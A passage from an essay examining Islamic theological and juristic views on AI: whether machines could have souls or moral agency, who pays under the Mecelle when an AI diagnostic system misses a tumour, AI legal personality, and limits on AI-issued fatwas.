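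Narrow AI is excluded because it lacks certain abilities, but a hypothetical machine that might have them is excluded because it lacks a soul. Why the soul should now decide the matter is not explained, even though the paper's own account of legal capacity lists reason, free will and moral awareness as its basic features. Saying that a machine cannot be a *mukallaf* because it has no *taklīf* only repeats the conclusion.

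*Kalām, Humans and AI* uses both arguments, denying agency to AI because it lacks reason, intention, *nafs* and *rūḥ*. But it qualifies this with "so far" and raises the question of whether engineers could program a system to be oriented towards the divine. The qualification makes sense for reason, since the article acknowledges that machines have proved theorems that had defeated people for decades or centuries, but it makes little sense for the *rūḥ*, which nobody expects a newer model to have.

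Better AI could in principle weaken the argument from abilities, but not the argument from the soul. A system that understood its obligations and chose whether to meet them would satisfy much of ʿAbd al-Jabbār's definition, perhaps everything except life.

The soul argument reaches the same conclusion about a pocket calculator as about a machine that reasons about right and wrong better than most people do. This makes the argument more durable but less informative. The texts that Ghaly and others cite say that God gives souls, not that only beings with souls can be responsible. If revelation had said the latter, a believer could accept the same conclusion for both machines.

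Those who base their case on what AI can and cannot do ought to be willing to change their minds, and it would help if they said what would persuade them. *Kalām, Humans and AI* says that AI outputs do not stem from intentions, but it proposes no test for distinguishing a real intention from a good imitation.

### Could God give a machine a soul?

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered a "theological objection" to thinking machines, which holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul and that God has given one to every man and woman but not to any animal or machine. Turing replied that this seriously restricts God's omnipotence. God could give a soul to an elephant if He saw fit, though one might expect Him to give it a better brain too, and the same could be true of a machine. Its builders would not be usurping God's power any more than parents do,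 since both only provide "mansions for the souls that He creates".

Turing was not very impressed by theological arguments, including his own, and he repeated the false belief that Muslims think women have no souls. He also said he would find the theological objection more convincing if it classed animals with humans. The Muslim jurists' classification does that, so it avoids one of his complaints. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord later defended the objection in *God, souls, and Turing* (2010) against what he considered a hasty dismissal.

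The Muslim philosopher Enis Doko reaches a conclusion closer to Turing's. In *Islamic Classical Theism and the Prospect of Strong Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that a Muslim who accepts classical theism, the traditional philosophical account of God, should be open to AI with genuine mental states. He gives one argument against the view that the mind is a separate substance and another that assumes this view is true, so a believer in souls cannot dismiss his conclusion just by saying that minds need souls. Genuine mental states would not make a machine a *mukallaf*, but they would bring it closer to ʿAbd al-Jabbār's knowing, perceiving and willing agent.

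Ghaly can accept that God has the power to ensoul a machine while denying that anyone has reason to think He has done so. A hadith describes an angel breathing the spirit into the fetus, but Ghaly cites no comparable text about machines, and it is hard to see what such a text would be. The lack of a text is a strong reply to anyone who claims that a particular robot has a soul, but it is weaker as proof that no robot could have one, because Qur'an 17:85 says that people have been given only a little knowledge. It supports a presumption against machine souls, which fits Ghaly's cautious wording.

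The absence of revelation addressed to machines may matter more for their moral agency than the absence of a soul. Ashʿarites hold that God creates every human act, that people merely "acquire" their acts, and that good and bad are whatever God declares them to be. On this view, lacking real causal power cannot disqualify a machine, because humans lack it too. An Ashʿarite can instead say that God has given commands to humans and not to machines. This is a simpler reason to deny *taklīf* to AI than its lack of a soul, and it applies however intelligent the machine is.

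A Muʿtazilite could not rely on this so easily. ʿAbd al-Jabbār thought that anyone with a sound and fully developed intellect recognises the wrongness of manifest injustice, and that revelation clarifies moral qualities acts already have. If a machine really had such an intellect, it would know some of what it ought to do even though no prophet had addressed it. A Muʿtazilite who wants to exclude machines would have to show that they lack this intellect or are not alive.

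On Ibn al-Qayyim's account, real sensation in a machine would be good evidence that it has a soul, since sensation requires both a soul and suitable organs. These organs play much the same part as the improved brain in Turing's elephant example. Behaviour is weaker evidence because it may have another cause. Al-Jazarī's automata moved like ensouled beings because he had designed them to, and a chatbot that complains of pain may be reproducing patterns from human writing.

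Still, a follower of Ibn al-Qayyim cannot easily say that behaviour is no evidence of a soul. People cannot see a goat's soul, but they can see that the goat pulls away from a hot iron and a plough does not. Ḥatḥūt, the physician at the Kuwait meeting who thought that no observation could reveal the soul's arrival, would presumably reject such evidence for machines too. He would then need another basis, such as scripture or long-standing agreement, for saying which kinds of creature have souls.

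If God gave a machine a soul, it would gain the soul's sanctity but not a duty to pray. Turing's reply therefore challenges Ghaly's claim about moral status much more directly than his claim about agency. By contrast, the examples of ʿAbd al-Jabbār and the jinn cast doubt on the reasons for denying agency to machines, but give no reason to think a machine has the sanctity of the soul.

### Are humans the best of creation?

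Some resistance to machine agency comes from a belief that God gave humans a unique rank. Muslim theologians have never agreed about that rank, and *Houston, al-Rāzī Has a Problem* (Malik, 2025) describes their long dispute over whether humans or angels are superior. Most Ashʿarites ranked prophets and righteous humans higher. They pointed out that God told the angels to bow to Adam and made him His deputy on earth, and they thought worship was worth more when it involved hardship. The Muʿtazilites and the philosophers ranked angels higher. A few theologians, including al-Taftāzānī (d. 1390), declined to judge because they lacked certainty.

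Fakhr al-Dīn al-Rāzī (d. 1210), one of the most influential Ashʿarites, defended human superiority over angels in one book, leaned towards the angels in another, and firmly sided with them in what scholars widely consider his last theological work. He remarked that people who rank humans higher must imagine angels as birds flying in the sky. Malik uses al-Rāzī's arguments to ask whether intelligent beings on other planets could surpass humans. He also reports Muzaffar Iqbal's view that Qur'an 17:70, which says that God preferred humans to "much of" what He created, leaves room for something better than humans.

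If al-Rāzī is right, a Muslim can protect the human place in creation without denying that a machine could be more intelligent than people. But this concession is limited, because rank is separate from accountability, and most scholars attribute *taklīf* to both humans and angels, whichever they rank higher. Muslims also know about angels from revelation, which contains nothing similar about machines.

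*Answering Divine Love* (2023) argues that pre-modern Sunni commentators distinguished humans from angels by a kind of knowledge and by stewardship of the earth, and that artificial superintelligence would remove both distinctions. The article instead draws on the mystic Ibn al-ʿArabī (d. 1240) and describes humans as distinctive because they can respond so fully to God's love, partly by imitating divine virtues that defy ordinary logic and partly by showing fragility and need. Like al-Attar, the author finds something important about humans in their weakness.

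Even this distinction may not be permanent. The article suggests that a superintelligence already responds in part to God's love but would have to develop these traits further to respond as humans do. On this view, the difference between humans and machines is partly one of degree, whereas in Ghaly's classification a thing either has a *rūḥ* or does not.

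## Who answers for what an AI does, and how should it be governed?

According to Ghaly, an AI system is property and cannot be liable for the losses it causes. Someone still has to bear those losses, and Islamic law handles this through *ḍamān*, liability to make good a loss, which it treats separately from sin. As AbuTaleb and colleagues point out in their Yaqeen Institute paper, classical jurists recognised that a person could be liable without having sinned, or sin without being liable. For example, a man who trips and breaks his neighbour's jar has not sinned, but he must replace it.

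### Who pays for a loss

Early jurists treated each kind of damage separately. General principles emerged only from the fourth and fifth Islamic centuries (roughly the tenth and eleventh centuries CE), according to the Turkish article *Mecelle-i Ahkâm-ı Adliyye’nin Külli Kâideleri Bağlamında İslam Hukukunda*. Ottoman jurists later put several of these principles near the beginning of the Mecelle, the civil code they compiled from Ḥanafī law between 1869 and 1876.

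Under Article 92, a person who directly causes a loss must pay for it even if he did not mean to. Under Article 93, someone whose act indirectly leads to a loss pays only if he acted intentionally. *Civil Responsibility* (2018), a Stanford law text, quotes both rules. The code gives the example of a man who cuts the cord of a hanging lamp, which then falls and breaks. He destroys the cord directly and the lamp indirectly.

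The word "intentionally" is misleading, though. Under a later article, the indirect causer is liable only if he did something he had no right to do. Someone who digs a well without the authorities' permission must pay for an animal that falls into it, even if he meant it no harm. If he digs on his own land, he owes nothing. AbuTaleb and colleagues also ask whether the act was impermissible, and add that its connection to the harm must be firmly established. This test matters for AI because few developers intend harm but some are careless.

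When one person causes harm directly and another contributes indirectly, the direct causer normally pays. If a passer-by throws the animal into the well, he is liable rather than the digger.

The rule for animals is more lenient. An owner owes nothing for damage that his animal does of its own accord. The Mecelle's eighth book, available in English as *wrongful appropriation and destruction terms of islamic jurisprudence*, gives the main exceptions. An owner must pay if he watches his animal eat someone else's property and does not stop it. He must also pay if he leaves a bull that gores or a dog that bites loose after neighbours have asked him to tie it up.

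Denying that AI has a soul therefore makes it harder for people to blame the machine, a consequence of Ghaly's classification that he does not draw out. If jurists compared an AI agent to an animal, its owner could often escape liability by saying that it acted of its own accord. If the agent is a tool, whoever made or used it is responsible for its acts.

AbuTaleb and colleagues reject comparisons of AI with a trained dog or a small child who breaks something in a shop. They argue that designers can restrict an AI system with guardrails, certainty thresholds and human approval, so its failures usually result from someone's decision to release it too early. This is persuasive for failures the designers could have foreseen, but less so for others, since the same paper describes large language models as black boxes whose creators cannot fully explain their answers. The rule about dangerous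 dogs is also closer to the paper's position than AbuTaleb and colleagues acknowledge. A company that keeps a system running after customers have reported a serious fault is in much the same position as the owner who ignored his neighbours.

The paper also holds that only a *mukallaf* can directly or indirectly cause harm, but the Mecelle's rule on children counts against this. A child who destroys someone's property must pay for it from his own property, or later if he has none yet, and his guardian owes nothing. Since small children bear no *taklīf*, liability for damage (*ḍamān*) cannot require moral agency. It does require someone who can own property, which a machine cannot do.

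### A missed tumour

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read chest scans. The system marks a scan as clear and a physician signs the report. Eight months later another scan shows a tumour, and treatment now costs $60,000 more than it would have at first.

*Civil Responsibility* notes that the Mecelle leaves out personal injuries. Jurists dealt with those through blood money and fixed or assessed payments for particular injuries. A court would therefore first have to accept that the extra cost of treatment is a recoverable loss, as is assumed here.

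Ghaly discusses such cases in *Islamic ethico-legal perspectives on medical accountability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), a chapter organised around God, the patient and the physician. He expects some requirements to stay the same: God must permit the treatment, the patient must consent to it and a competent physician must carry it out. On competence, AbuTaleb and colleagues cite a hadith that makes anyone who practises medicine without being known as a practitioner liable for the harm he does. An unqualified person who signed the report could therefore owe the full $60,000.

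A qualified physician is a harder case. The tumour did the damage and the physician failed to stop it, so he is at most an indirect causer. He should pay if he signed without opening the scan, or if he ignored other clear signs of cancer. He cannot excuse himself by saying the machine decided. Albada (2025), in *The Shariah Guidelines for Programmers and Users in the Artificial Intelligence System*, a study in a University of Kufa journal, rejects that excuse from someone who uses AI to forge documents, because the forger chose to use the program and directed it. The physician's motives are better, but he also chose to rely on the system.

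Ghaly thinks individual liability is no longer enough. He proposes that a medical team could be jointly liable, a licensing institution could bear corporate liability, and AI developers could be liable too. If the hospital gave its physicians forty seconds for each scan, most of the fault is the hospital's, and a court might make it pay, for illustration, $40,000 and the physician $20,000. Ghaly's "medical team" would also have to include the managers who set that limit.

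The licensing body should answer for a careless approval, for instance if it never tested the system on patients like this one. In the example of the well, official permission protects the digger, and by analogy a licence could protect a hospital or developer that relied on it in good faith. If so, it would be unfair to the patient to excuse the licensing body as well.

Albada compares a programmer to a craftsman, who must pay for the harm his product does if he was negligent. If the developer knew that the system often missed tumours behind the heart and did not tell the hospital, the developer should probably pay the whole $60,000.

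But suppose nobody was at fault. The developer published the error rate, the licensing body tested the system properly, the hospital allowed enough time, and the physician looked carefully for a tumour that no one could have seen. An indirect causer who has done nothing wrong owes nothing, so the patient bears the entire $60,000. This seems harsh, because the developer and the hospital both profit from the system.

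There are a few ways to avoid that result. Albada cites a maxim that an indirect cause counts as the direct one when there can be no direct actor. If a court applied this to the developer, the developer would have to pay without being at fault, but so would the makers of many other well-made tools. The Mecelle does sometimes impose liability without fault. A person who wrongfully takes property must pay if it is lost, even if the loss is not his fault, but the hospital has not taken anything wrongfully. A more promising maxim in the same code is that whoever benefits from a thing must also bear its burdens.

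Classical jurists also had the killer's *ʿāqila*, mainly his male relatives on his father's side, jointly pay the blood money for an accidental killing. A compensation fund could similarly spread the cost when a patient is harmed and no one is to blame. If one scan in 2,000 led to such a loss, at $60,000 each, a levy of $30 per scan would cover it. This seems the fairest solution, since it compensates the patient without pretending that someone did wrong. It also fits a principle Ghaly invokes for workers who lose their jobs to AI, that people with more power bear more responsibility and people with less deserve more protection.

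### Could an AI be a legal person?

Cases where no one is to blame are also a reason to consider giving AI some legal status. If the diagnostic system could hold its own money, the patient could claim compensation from it.

Ghaly says that robots cannot be liable because they are not human, but Islamic law already lets some non-human things hold property and owe debts. The main example is the endowment (*waqf*), property that a donor permanently sets aside for a mosque, a school or the poor. Although an endowment has no soul, reason or will, it can collect rent and owe money to a builder, with an administrator acting for it. Scholars disagree about whether the classical rules gave endowments legal personality in the modern sense, but Egypt's civil code of 1948 lists them among its legal persons.

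The law can also grant capacity for only some purposes. Saudi Arabia's civil code, in MISA's *Civil Transactions Law* (2025), gives a partially incompetent person the domicile of his legal representative, but allows him his own for transactions he has the capacity to perform. A jurist could similarly grant an AI system only the capacity to hold a compensation fund. This would not make the system a *mukallaf*, just as a mosque's endowment has no duty to pray.

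Albada opposes legal personality for AI. He argues that it falls outside traditional *fiqh* and conflicts with the principles of *taklīf* and *ḍamān*, because a machine has no intention or discernment. He acknowledges that some schools extended *ḍamān* to damage by animals, children and even machines, but insists that the debt falls on the owner, designer or user. His argument is too broad, because it would also deny legal personality to an endowment, which has no intention or discernment either.

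A better objection is that people set up and oversee every endowment. A donor chose its purpose, and a judge can dismiss an administrator who mismanages it. An AI system would be set up by its developers, who might use its legal personality to protect themselves from liability. If the company put only $10,000 in the system's account, the patient would win the case and still be $50,000 short. The law could require a larger balance or insurance, but then it might as well require the company to insure itself. The soul argument does not rule out a limited legal status for AI, but there is little reason to create one as long as a solvent company is liable for each system.

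The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) leaves open whether to grant AI legal personality and recommends a study of the question. This suggests that the Academy does not think lacking a soul settles it.

### What people should not delegate

People must keep control of decisions if they are to answer for what AI does. According to CILE, Rashwani warned against delegating ethical decisions to AI at its winter school in September 2024, and wanted to restrict AI to collecting data and checking facts. In the tumour case, the system could measure a shadow on the scan, but a physician would decide whether to order a biopsy. This boundary is hard to maintain in practice, because even when a system only reports that a scan is clear, a busy physician may rely on that report alone to decide what happens next.

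Mutaz al-Khatib, who teaches Islamic ethics at the same college as Rashwani, accepted that AI could make fatwas quicker and easier to obtain. But he worried that people would lose personal contact with the mufti, that nobody could see how the algorithm reached its answer, that its data might be biased, and that muftis would lose their moral responsibilities. He wanted human oversight and transparent algorithms, with a trained mufti still judging each case in its context.

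AbuTaleb and colleagues propose a similar limit in more detail. They would allow AI to pass on settled rulings, which even a child can do by reading from a book, and would allow qualified scholars to use it for research. They would not allow it to issue fatwas independently or apply general rules to someone's personal circumstances. On this view, a chatbot may state the number of daily prayers, but it should refer a diabetic who asks about fasting in Ramadan to a scholar. Dubai's Virtual Ifta service would seem acceptable if it answered only settled questions about prayer.

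One of their reasons will weaken as models improve. They cite tests from 2024 in which legal AI tools gave false or fabricated answers 17 to 34 per cent of the time, but they concede that newer models rarely invent citations and more often misapply real ones. They also admit that for many Muslims who live far from qualified scholars, the practical alternative to AI is no guidance. They still classify easier access as an improvement and not a necessity, which someone in that position might reasonably dispute.

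Their argument from accountability is more durable. A scholar forms an intention, can explain how he reached a ruling and is personally liable for it. The paper calls this "accountable authorship" and states that it does not depend on a theory of what cognition is made of. The paper also mentions that AI lacks spiritual insight, which is closer to Ghaly's concerns, but its rule against autonomous fatwas would still hold without that point. Its position on liability relies on AI's lack of sentience, will and moral agency, not on the *rūḥ*.

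The International Islamic Fiqh Academy does not rely on it either. At the May 2025 session, its council ruled that developing and using AI is permissible by default, on six conditions. The purpose, funding and results must be lawful, and the technology must bring benefit and prevent harm. It must not insult religions, violate privacy and other rights, or threaten security, and people must use it honestly and transparently. These conditions concern what people do with AI, and the resolution does not mention the soul or *taklīf*, even though the session's papers on legal capacity had all denied *taklīf* to AI. The council also reviewed its earlier resolution on praying behind a telephone, radio or television, but it did not rule on robot imams. It also did not say who should pay when AI causes a loss.

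Governments have produced their own principles, though Ghaly found in 2023 that these made little use of the Islamic tradition. Dubai's 2019 guidelines addressed a global audience. Qatar's national strategy of the same year called for AI ethics rooted in the local context but gave almost no detail. ICESCO, an intergovernmental cultural organisation, and SDAIA, the Saudi data authority, attempted to do better with the *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026). Fifty-three member countries approved it in March 2025, and the Academy's council reviewed it before issuing the resolution. A charter can state shared values, but national law is still needed to determine who owes the $60,000 in the case of the missed tumour.

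### How people should treat robots

Ghaly proposes that people's duties to God, to a robot's owner and to their own character should regulate how they treat the robot, even though it has no soul.

The duty to the owner is the easiest to explain. A visitor who smashes the hospital's robot has directly destroyed property and must pay for it, as if he had smashed a window. But this duty does not restrain an owner who torments his own robot at home. For that case, Ghaly has to rely on God and character, and he cites a hadith in which the Prophet says that God has prescribed *iḥsān*, or moral excellence, in everything. In the same hadith, the Prophet tells people to sharpen the knife before they slaughter an animal and to spare it suffering. This example involves a creature that can feel pain, though "everything" is broad enough to include a machine.

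The argument from character also depends partly on psychology. If abusing lifelike robots makes people crueller to humans and animals, a virtuous person has a strong reason not to do it. If it has no such effect, Ghaly could still say that enjoying imitation cruelty is a vice in itself. This is plausible for a robot that screams, but much less plausible for one that sorts parcels.

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its AI models, according to *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (Business Standard, October 2026). The company has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, which leaves open the possibility that people owe something to the models themselves. Ghaly's reasons for restraint would apply even if everyone were certain that people owe the models nothing.
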